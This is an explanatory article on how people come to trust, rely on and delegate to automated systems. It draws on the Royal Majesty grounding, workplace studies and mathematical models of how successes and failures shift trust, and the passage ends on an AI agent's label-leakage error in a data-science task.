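# How people come to trust automated systems through use, and what they then let those systems decide

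## Trust, reliance and delegation

Research on trust in automation is part of human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines. Researchers use the term "operator" for a person who works through an automated system, such as a pilot with an autopilot, a plant operator with an automatic pump controller, or an engineer supervising an AI agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands). An operator can usually accept what the system does, check it or override it. Researchers study what leads operators to choose one of these options, and whether their choice suits what the system can do.

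*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-cited review, opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground, while operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable from the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, and does not account for drift.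 It signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps and two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the flag. For more than 34 hours (Lee and See give 24), wind and sea carried the ship off its track, and nobody on the bridge noticed.

The officers checked the ship's position by plotting it on a chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the position from the same receiver. A separate radio-based system, Loran-C, gave the true position when the ship grounded, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Two officers testified that they compared the systems occasionally, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. On the last evening the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the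 Boston traffic lanes because it appeared when and where he expected it, but it was probably another buoy, marking a wreck 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never found the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the traffic lanes, then blue and white water dead ahead. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship struck a shoal near Nantucket. The grounding injured nobody and cost about $7 million.

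The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes. The others were poor training, flaws in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw and heard. The NTSB suggested that the overreliance may have developed because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, leading the officers to believe that they no longer needed the traditional second source of position.

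Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School studied three paper mills for the book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators who used to examine the pulp itself now had to judge it from a computer screen. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that some operators depended on a machine they did not trust, while others relied on it so completely that they missed problems on the mill floor that did not show on their screens. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a more critical review, describes a "crisis of trust" at the mills, where workers were unsure what the symbols on the screen meant or what pressing a button did. Lee and See quote one operator from the book who had run a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and who felt "uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". The suspicion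 is understandable, because computerisation had removed the evidence that operators would have used to check the computer.

### Three terms

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when they are unsure of the outcome and vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or leaving it in control, whether or not the user trusts it. Delegation means giving a system the authority to decide or act, for one task or as a standing arrangement. The Royal Majesty's navigator delegated the steering to the autopilot when he set it to follow the programmed track. The officers relied on the GPS each time they copied a position from it onto the chart.

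Trust, reliance and delegation do not always occur together. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a bank analyst, whom Zuboff calls Linda Winthrop, who had to take most of her information from a central data system. She had little or no trust in it. Her data sometimes disappeared, and even when everything ran smoothly she doubted that the system was performing the right calculations. So she kept parallel records and reworked most of the figures by hand, which almost doubled the time a report took. The bank had delegated the work to the system, and Winthrop relied on it without trusting it. If a deadline had been an hour away, she would have had no time to rework anything and would have had to send out figures she distrusted. Lack of time can also prevent people from relying on a system they trust. Lee and See mention operators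 who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it.

Not all researchers separate trust from reliance in this way. When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition came from research on organisations and made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, found no consensus on a definition and counted actual use of a system among the measures of trust. Lee and See insisted that trust is an attitude because it is only one influence on whether people use a system. In a framework they took from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. The later steps also depend on things such as workload, the effort of engaging the system, and self-confidence,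 which here means the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system. A researcher who equated trust with use would have to conclude that Winthrop trusted the data system, and could not ask whether trust leads to use.

### Matching trust to what a system can do

Misuse is relying on a system where it is not good enough, and disuse is rejecting it where it is good enough. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, the diagonal represents perfect calibration. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which tends to produce misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which tends to produce disuse.

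The link between distrust and disuse is weaker than the graph suggests. Zuboff describes another bank, which installed a system to do routine credit calculations. Six months later, none of the department's twenty analysts had used it. "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" one of them asked. The analyst objected to the system doing the analysts' work, and proof that its calculations were correct would not have answered that objection.

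Calibration needs two finer measures alongside it, which Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode rather than to the whole system, and temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes from moment to moment. On the Royal Majesty, specificity failed. High trust in the GPS had been roughly correct for three and a half years, but within an hour of leaving Bermuda it was badly misplaced, because the receiver had changed mode and the officers still trusted it as much as before.

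### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other.

Performance is what the system does and has done, including its reliability and predictability. The Royal Majesty's officers had years of information about their system's performance, nearly all of it favourable.

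Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. The officers depended on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, using the same speed and compass readings, the two positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm could not sound. The NTSB thought it likely that the officers did not know of this limitation.

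Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as they intended. The receiver's manufacturer had designed it in the mid to late 1980s as a stand-alone device, when navigators commonly used dead reckoning. The autopilot's designers did not expect a device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send anything except satellite positions. Each design made sense for its intended use, and the failure came from combining them.

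Operators also use one kind of information about a system to infer another. They take a long run of good results as a sign that the mechanism is sound, and they use a clear statement of purpose to judge how the system is likely to perform. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be sturdier than trust based on one, though the evidence Lee and See cite for this comes from relationships between people.

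Trust between people often begins with observed performance and ends in something like faith. Bonnie Muir, who developed one of the early theories of trust in machines, expected that trust to develop in the same order. Her later experiments with Neville Moray showed that the order could reverse. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started with high trust in its purpose, before they had seen it do much. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed stages and develops from whatever information is available, which for a new machine is often a manual.

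### The feedback loop

Trust and reliance affect each other in a loop. The operator observes some of the system's performance, directly or on a display, and forms beliefs about the system. Trust shifts with those beliefs. Along with self-confidence, workload and perceived risk, trust changes how far the operator relies on the system, and that reliance determines what the operator can observe next.

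How much an operator can learn about automation without relying on it depends on the type of automation. If software highlights possible targets on a screen, an operator can observe its performance while ignoring its suggestions. But an operator can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump, so one who has switched to manual control gets no evidence that the controller has improved. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a controller becomes reliable again.

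The loop can also magnify small differences in trust. Two operators may trust a new controller almost equally, but only one trusts it enough to switch it on. That operator sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other doesn't see it work, and their trust may stay low or decline. After some weeks they may hold quite different opinions of the same machine. Lee and See suggest that this accounts for some of the large differences between individuals in experiments. The twenty bank analysts were in the second operator's position, because they had no experience of the credit system that could change their minds about it.

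High trust can sustain itself, because operators may look less often at a system they trust and so miss occasional faults that would have lowered their trust. This is one route to complacency, which means checking a system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. The Royal Majesty's officers had a further problem, because the checks they did make could not have revealed the error. At each hourly plot, they compared the receiver's position with a map display driven by the same receiver, and each time the two agreed.

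Performance depends on circumstances outside the loop, such as weather and maintenance. In February 1995, four months before the accident, someone moved the ship's GPS antenna, and its cable then ran where a crew member could trip over it. Any good record from before the move applied to a slightly different installation.

### A word from human relations

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation as it does how they deal with each other. He was interested in supervisory control, which the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In the 1980s, Muir took up theories of trust between people and tested them in the laboratory. Zuboff, who studied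 real workplaces in the same period, found that trust in a new technology grew out of trial and error, then understanding, and finally a leap of faith.

In organisations, trust takes the place of supervision when nobody can watch everything a colleague does. An operator in charge of a system too complex to understand fully is in a similar position, which is one reason to use the word "trust" for automation too. Lee and See also point out that people respond to computers socially. In one line of research, submissive users preferred software that phrased its advice as "Perhaps you should do this", while dominant users preferred more forceful wording.

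Some would say that people can rely on machines but cannot, properly speaking, trust them. On this view, trust between people rests on loyalty and goodwill, and it runs in both directions because each side knows what the other expects. A machine has no goodwill and no awareness that anyone depends on it. People may feel betrayed when a friend fails to turn up, but they treat a failed pump controller as a maintenance problem.

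Lee and See accept much of the premise. They write that automation lacks intentions, and that the analogy with trust between people is hardest to sustain for purpose, which matters most between people. But designers have intentions and build them into their machines, and people readily attribute motives to a machine that talks. Their main reply is that researchers can measure trust consistently and that it predicts reliance, as in Lee and Moray's experiments of the early 1990s.

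An experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and two colleagues, which Lee and See discuss, gives some support to both sides of the argument over whether the concept of trust applies to machines. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. In one condition they knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, and in another they believed a second human operator was taking over, although the same controller did the work. Trust developed similarly in both conditions and dropped quickly when performance declined. It was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants thought they were dealing with a machine, which supports applying the concept to machines. But delegation also depended on how participants believed others saw them only when they thought the other operator was human, which fits the objection that trust in a machine lacks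 the two-way part of trust between people.

Researchers can measure people's trust in a machine and use it to predict their behavior, but this does not show that trusting a machine makes moral sense. Fear of harmless spiders can also be measured quite reliably and predicts what people do, even though the fear is unwarranted. Such measurements are enough for anyone who wants to know when operators will hand over control. Questions of loyalty or good faith have to be directed at the people who built the machine or put it to work.

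Sheridan expects that as automation becomes more intelligent, trusting it will increasingly resemble trusting another person, and users will come to judge it on qualities such as fairness and loyalty. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test and presents no data.

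## How successes and failures change trust

Most studies of trust in automation measure it once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) point out in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that a single rating cannot show whether a person's trust was rising or falling. To find out how one success or failure changes trust, researchers have to ask for a new rating after every use.

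### A pasteurisation plant with two faults

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray measured how people's trust changed as they ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. According to a summary by Yang and colleagues, trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault.

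The drop outlasted the trial that caused it. In the first of four experiments with such a plant, Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that faults went on affecting trust for several trials, whether they were brief or continuing. Lee and Moray captured this with a time-series model, in which trust depends partly on its own earlier value. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives the equation, here with the last term renamed:

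Trust(t) = φ1·Trust(t−1) + A1·Performance(t) + A1·φ2·Performance(t−1) + A2·Fault(t) + A2·φ3·Fault(t−1) + error(t)

The first term carries over part of the trust from the previous trial. Performance is the plant's output, and Fault indicates whether a pump fault occurred. Each appears twice, once for the current trial and once for the previous one. The coefficients φ and A come from fitting the equation to people's ratings.

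The carry-over term explains why recovery takes time. Suppose φ1 is 0.6 and a fault takes two points off trust. Leaving the other terms aside, 1.2 of those points are still missing one trial later, about 0.7 after two trials and about 0.4 after three. The effect of each event fades like this, so only recent events matter much. Because the equation is linear, a given fault lowers trust by the same amount whether the operator has seen three good trials or three hundred.

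Participants may have tied their ratings to performance more closely than they would have unprompted, because the instructions told them to "assess the plant's performance" on four criteria: its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* raises this as a possible bias. Two faults in fifty trials are also very little data for estimating how a fault affects trust, and they don't show how people respond to a system that fails regularly.

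### An aid that is often wrong

Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a system that failed much more often. Each participant looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 recognition trials that followed, the participant saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. A decision aid then suggested left or right, the participant gave a final answer, and the screen showed whether that answer was correct. With only two options, participants could work out from this whether the aid had been right.

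After every trial, participants rated their trust in the aid on a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but did not know how often it was right.

The researchers recorded the unaided answer, the advice and the final answer separately, so they could compare trials in which the aid did the same thing but the person acted differently.

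| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two further combinations hardly ever occurred, since people rarely abandon an answer that the aid has just confirmed, and the researchers left them out.

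Good advice raised trust, and bad advice lowered it by roughly three times as much. In trials where the person was right at both the start and the end, good advice raised trust by 1.2 points and bad advice lowered it by 3.7. Lee and Moray found the same imbalance with two faults in fifty trials, and Dietrich Manzey's experiments found it with one or two failures after a run of successes. In this study, the imbalance also appeared with as many as 12 failures in 40 trials, so it does not depend on failures being very rare.

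How much trust people lost after bad advice also depended on whether their final answer was right. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary patients whom a diagnostic system wrongly declares to be at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway, which finds polyps in time to save his life. The other cannot afford an examination and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but the second patient has more reason to be angry with it. In the experiment, participants whose first answer was right lost 5.0 points of trust when bad advice led them to switch to a wrong one, and 3.7 points when they ignored the advice and stayed right.

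Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias and find it disconcerting, because a good result may be due more to the person than to the aid. Operators who keep catching a system's errors in time could end up trusting it more than its errors warrant. The comparison is weakened, however, by the fact that participants chose whether to follow the advice. Those who ignored it may have been surer of their memory on that trial, or may already have doubted the aid, in which case they would have learned less from its mistake.

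When the aid was right, trust rose by about the same amount whether or not people followed its advice. It rose by 1.9 points when they did and by 1.6 when they rejected the advice and got the answer wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people protected their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for helping them avoid a mistake, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

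People also judged the aid against their own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points among those who had been wrong on their own and by 1.2 among those who had been right. Incorrect advice lowered trust by 5.0 points among those who had been right and by 4.2 among those who had been wrong, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues count this comparison with oneself as another bias. It looks more reasonable under Lee and See's definition, which ties trust to a person's goals, because advice that corrects a mistake helps more than advice that confirms a right answer. A skilled operator's trust might therefore grow less than a beginner's when both watch the same system do equally well.

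After the fortieth trial, average trust was 56.6 in the group with the 70% reliable aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of each change in trust. They concluded that people end up trusting an unreliable aid less because its extra failures accumulate.

However, adding up the average gains and losses overestimates the difference in final trust between the groups. A 90% reliable aid succeeds on eight more of the forty trials than a 70% reliable one. If each of those trials raised trust by about 1.5 points instead of lowering it by about 4.3, the two groups would have finished about 45 points apart, but they finished 25 apart. Unless the groups began at quite different levels, the gains and losses per trial must have varied with reliability after all, and the experiment may have been too small to detect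 it. One would expect some variation, because a person who already trusts an aid at 90 out of 100 has little room to go up.

### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which the size of each step depends on where trust stands and how much experience lies behind it. It keeps two running totals for each person, a for good experience and b for bad, and trust is the good share of the total:

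trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds ws to a, and each failure adds wf to b. The starting values of a and b represent the expectations a person has before using the system. Their ratio sets the initial level of trust, and the larger they are, the more experience it takes to change that level. In the full mathematical version, trust at each moment follows a beta distribution (a bell-like or lopsided curve between 0 and 1) with parameters a and b. The formula gives the distribution's mean, and the distribution narrows as a and b grow.

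Suppose someone starts with a = b = 50 and has the weights from one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, ws = 20 and wf = 50.

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| After nine successes | 230 | 50 | 0.82 |
| After one failure | 230 | 100 | 0.70 |
| After twelve more successes | 470 | 100 | 0.82 |

The single failure doubles b from 50 to 100, so a must also double, from 230 to 460, to restore the old ratio. Each success adds 20 to a, so this takes 230 ÷ 20 = 11.5 successes, or twelve in practice, which is more than came before the failure. How much ten uses show about the system itself is a separate, statistical question.

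Each new experience changes trust less as experience accumulates. In the example, the first success raises trust by 0.08 and the ninth by only 0.01. Someone whose first experience was a failure would drop from 0.50 to 0.33, but after 99 successes a failure would lower trust only from 0.98 to 0.95. Full recovery from that smaller drop would still take 102 further successes, because the person has to double a much larger total. The model thus separates how far trust falls from how long it takes to recover, which people tend to conflate when they talk about fragile trust.

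A long record also makes the model slow to respond when a system changes. In the example, if a system worked 100 times and then broke for good, trust would not fall to 0.50 until the fortieth failure in a row. A real operator would surely give up on it sooner. Lee and Moray's equation handles this case better because older experience counts for less over time. Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant, and they list this first among their model's limitations.

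### Where trust settles

With constant ability, the model predicts a level at which trust will settle. Let r be the probability that the system succeeds on any one use. After n uses it will have succeeded about rn times and failed about (1−r)n times. If a0 and b0 are the starting totals, then

trust ≈ (a0 + rn·ws) / (a0 + b0 + rn·ws + (1−r)n·wf)

As n grows, the starting totals become negligible beside the rest. Dividing the top and bottom by n leaves

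long-run trust = r·ws / (r·ws + (1−r)·wf)

With the same weights as before, long-run trust in a system that is right 90% of the time is 18 / (18 + 5), or 0.78. At 80% it is 0.62, and at 70% it is 0.48. The weights multiply the odds that the system is right by ws/wf, which is 0.4. A system that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so trust settles at odds of 3.6 to 1. If successes and failures had equal weight, long-run trust would equal the system's actual reliability.

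Under the model, Yang and colleagues' larger steps down are weaker evidence than they seem that failures weigh more than successes. Suppose a person weighs the two equally and uses a system that is right three times out of four, and their trust has settled at 0.75. Trust can stay at that level only if each failure cancels three successes, so each step down must be three times as large as a step up, even though the person has no bias against failures. Average trust in the three groups ended between about 57 and 82 out of 100, and at such levels a person without that bias would show a ratio of roughly three to one.

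When Guo and Yang fitted their model of trust to individual people, the weight for failures (wf) was generally larger than the weight for successes (ws). If people expect machines to be nearly perfect, a failure would surprise them more than a success, which might explain the larger weight.

In the model, the imbalance reverses for someone who already distrusts the system. With a = 20 and b = 80, a success would raise trust from 0.20 to 0.33, while a failure would lower it only to 0.13. Distrust should therefore be fairly easy to repair in people who keep watching the system work, which Zuboff's bank analysts could not do because they never switched their credit system on.

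### Testing the model on 39 people

The ratings that Guo and Yang used came from an earlier experiment with 39 participants. Each participant steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones also gave threat alerts, which were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials, and the session took about an hour.

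Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the drones' successes and failures, what the other 38 people had done, and a sample of the person's own ratings (the first ten and every tenth one after). The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, a model from 2015. The comparison used reduced versions of those two models, based only on the drones' performance, so it mostly tests the rule for updating trust. Part of the accuracy came from asking the person for new ratings. The error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every twenty-fifth trial.

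The model predicted some participants' ratings less accurately than others'. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types, based on how large the model's errors were and how low each person's trust was. Trust among "Bayesian decision makers", the largest group, responded to the drones' performance and then settled. Trust among "oscillators" swung sharply throughout. "Disbelievers" had low trust however the drones performed, and four participants reported almost none from start to finish.

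The data do not fully support these labels. A participant counted as Bayesian largely because the model fitted them well, but a strict Bayesian trying to estimate the drones' reliability would have given successes and failures equal weight. An hour with one system also cannot show whether an oscillator would oscillate with another. Guo and Yang suggest that the types may reflect personal characteristics, such as a general propensity to trust machines, but they did not test this.

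A curve for the average participant could be misleading because it would include the four disbelievers, who had hardly any trust to lose. Later modellers have also fitted each person separately. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) returns to linear equations but switches between several sets of them, so that good and bad performance can have unequal effects. It also gives each supervisor their own coefficients.

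### Why a trust rating need not be a probability

Yang and colleagues had people rate on a slider how much they trusted the aid. The wording at the two ends of the slider did not tie ratings to how often the aid was right, so someone whose trust settles at 0.78 in a system that is right 90% of the time does not necessarily underestimate it.

The same experiment gives a reason for caution in treating trust ratings as beliefs about an aid's accuracy. People with the 90% aid averaged 81.6 on the slider, then 64.9 and 72.1 on two longer trust questionnaires a few minutes later. For the 80% aid, the three averages were 73.8, 54.1 and 55.9. If all three scores expressed beliefs about the aid's accuracy, the participants would have held three different beliefs at once. In the drone experiment, the researchers asked people separately how reliable the drones seemed and how much they trusted them.

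Lee and See's distinction between beliefs and attitudes explains the difference. Trust is an attitude, a partly emotional evaluation of what someone believes about a system. Two operators could agree that a controller works 90% of the time and still trust it differently because only one of them would have to clean up after a failure. For that operator, giving failures extra weight might be sensible.

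Ratings are still useful for comparisons. Trust after the fortieth trial rose by about 1.3 points for every extra percentage point of reliability, even though each participant saw only one aid. But a rating of 78 does not by itself show that people undertrust a system. To find that out, researchers have to ask people how often they expect the system to be right and compare the answer with how often it is right.

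### Reports that do not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 240 participants worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each participant completed ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their belief that the AI would be correct in future.

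The stated belief did not change at all after 67.3% of the trials, and it changed by less than five points after 76.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every success raises trust a little and every failure lowers it.

An earlier analysis of the same data had reported that people learn from feedback but learn too little. The benchmark was a calculation much like Guo and Yang's, with a weight of one for every success and every failure:

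expected accuracy = (S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's opening belief, c and f count the AI's correct and incorrect answers so far, and S is the weight of the opening belief, measured in past observations. The slope between the actual changes and the benchmark's changes was 0.494, where 1 would mean that people changed their reports as much as the benchmark changed. When Biswas and colleagues left out the trials in which people did not change their reports, the slope rose to 0.949. The average of roughly one half thus combined many reports that did not change with a minority that changed about as much as the benchmark.

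Rounding alone could produce much of the pattern, so it doesn't show that people either learn nothing or learn perfectly. For example, a person with an opening belief of 70% and an S of 10 might answer only in multiples of ten. One success should raise the belief to 73%, which they still report as 70%. One failure should lower it to 64%, which they report as 60%, so the reported drop is ten points when the belief fell by about six. Selecting the trials in which a report moved also tends to select the larger movements, and Biswas and colleagues present the second figure only as a description of the data.

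A person may leave the slider where it was because their belief has not changed, because it has changed too little to be worth reporting, or because they have grown tired of answering the same question thirty times. People moved the slider somewhat more often in the first three trials of a task (about 37%) than in later trials (between 29% and 33%). That would fit fatigue, but it would equally fit opinions that settle with experience.

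Biswas and colleagues can rule out some explanations for why some participants' reports did not change. Participants who never changed a report in thirty trials had seen feedback that differed from their beliefs as much as other participants' feedback did. Their beliefs were also inaccurate, starting an average of 29.5 points from the AI's true accuracy and ending a task just as far away, while other participants narrowed the gap from 30.5 points to 21.1. Measures of AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not separately predict which sets of ten reports would look flat.

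How strongly the feedback contradicted a person's current belief predicted whether their reported belief changed. When the contradiction was equally strong, people were also less likely to change their report after the AI had been right than after it had been wrong. This agrees with the other experiments, in which failures affected trust more than successes did, but Biswas and colleagues note that it could also result from coarse reporting or from high beliefs that had no room to rise.

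The finding changes how one should read the earlier averages. Yang and colleagues report that a success added 1.2 points of trust on average. Most participants may have moved the slider slightly each time, or they may have left it alone for several trials and then moved it by five points. Either habit could produce that average. The difference matters to a designer who wants people to notice that a system has become worse. If people respond weakly to everything, the designer could make each piece of feedback stronger. If small pieces of evidence mostly have no effect, a running summary of the system's record might work better, and Biswas and colleagues propose testing such summaries.

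### Trust over years of work

All these results come from sessions lasting between half an hour and three days. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session and measure trust and reliance right afterwards, so they cannot show whether an effect lasts. Participants in such studies also have little to lose. For example, Yang and colleagues paid theirs $10 and a bonus of at most $5.

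Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts readily pointed out the system's flaws but had come to trust it. This fits a model in which failures slow the growth of trust without preventing it. A person who weighs failures two and a half times as heavily as successes will still put considerable trust in a system that usually works, after enough use.

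The study cannot confirm the model in any detail. It relied on interviews, and people looking back over several years cannot report how one failure among many changed their trust. The experts interviewed also still had the system. A company whose planners had lost all trust in such a tool might well have scrapped it, and the study would then have missed them because it asked about long-term use.

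Controlled experiments by the same researchers fill part of the gap. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) examined how the timing of an AI's errors affects people's willingness to follow its advice. It started from the observation that people are overly sensitive to incidental errors even when overall performance is good. Patricia Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines this work with the interviews and an experiment on delivery planning that ran over four sessions in two weeks. People grew more tolerant of an AI system's errors as they became more familiar with it, as Guo and Yang's shrinking steps would predict, and trust could recover. Kahr adds that the recovery may not always be appropriate.

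Kahr also found that some first experiences anchored people's behaviour, leaving them relying on the system too much or too little for a time. This finding fits the model less well. In Guo and Yang's model, the order of events doesn't affect where trust ends up, because nine successes and one failure produce the same totals in any sequence. In Lee and Moray's equation, order matters, but the most recent events count most. Neither gives the first few uses more weight than later ones. The feedback loop between trust and reliance could give them that weight if an early failure puts a person off using the system. Kahr also found that trust and reliance followed different paths over time, so first experiences may anchor people's behaviour without anchoring their trust.

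The experts at the logistics company found the system trustworthy overall, but they still overrode correct decisions when they wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. A researcher who looked only at the overrides might have taken them as a sign of distrust.

Frequent attempts to improve the system also disrupted trust. The experts found it harder to understand and control a system that was inconsistent and kept changing. The laboratory models don't account for this, because they assume the machine stays the same from the first use to the hundredth. An update could make part of the experts' experience out of date, much as moving the Royal Majesty's antenna had weakened the case for relying on its past record. The experts might then have to relearn where the system tended to go wrong, even if the new version made fewer mistakes.

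## Trust when the results cannot be seen

Participants in most of the experiments above learned within moments whether the machine had been right. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get this information, which is called outcome feedback. Someone who gets a forecast, a contract summary or a data analysis from an AI system may find out much later whether it was sound, or never. People still come to trust or distrust such systems, so they must be using other evidence.

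### Agreement and reputation

People who cannot see a system's results can use their own opinions to judge it instead. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they know little about its performance. Without any performance information, participants judged the model by how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt sure of their own answers. The effect also depended on how confident they were when they disagreed with the model, and it changed once they learned how well the model did overall.

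Whether this is a good method depends on the person. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the person is right with probability p, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p·m + (1−p)·(1−m)

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate model | Agreement with a 70% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
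| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 30% | 34% | 42% |

If a person is nearly always right, how often they agree with a model closely tracks the model's accuracy, so it makes sense to judge models on the tasks one feels sure about. A person who is right only 60% of the time will agree with the good model just four percentage points more often than with the mediocre one, and would need many hundreds of tasks to tell them apart. Someone who is confident but usually wrong will agree more often with the worse model and therefore prefer it.

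The calculation also assumes that the person and the model make unrelated mistakes. If both share a popular misconception, they will agree and both be wrong. And people need the least help with the tasks they feel sure about, so agreement on those tasks may be weak evidence of how accurate the model is on the rest.

People also base their trust in a system on what others tell them about it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust in a model depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe, and that the effect of the stated accuracy can change with what they observe. Operators who cannot see a system's results cannot adjust their trust in the stated figure this way.

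More information does not necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people followed a model's recommendations more often, whether correct or not, when they were given details of its training data, design or performance. They followed some incorrect recommendations on tasks they would have got right alone. An overall accuracy figure does not show which piece of advice is wrong. It may not even apply to the cases at hand. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) points out that models can perform quite differently on data unlike their test data.

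### Errors that stay hidden

An operator who never learns of an error will probably count it as a success. If a system is right 80% of the time and half of its errors stay hidden, it will seem right 90% of the time.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a task in which the most likely error was hard to see. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They had an AI agent to write the code, and they thought aloud as they worked. The company had used the same task to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI.

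As the task description stated, the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute. When the agent had only the task description, it built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions. Suppose an analyst defines a leaver as anyone who works long hours and attends few meetings, then trains a model to predict leavers from their hours and meetings. The model will recover the analyst's definition and score very well without learning anything about who leaves. This flaw, called label leakage, is hard to catch because its main symptom is high accuracy, which people normally take as a good sign.

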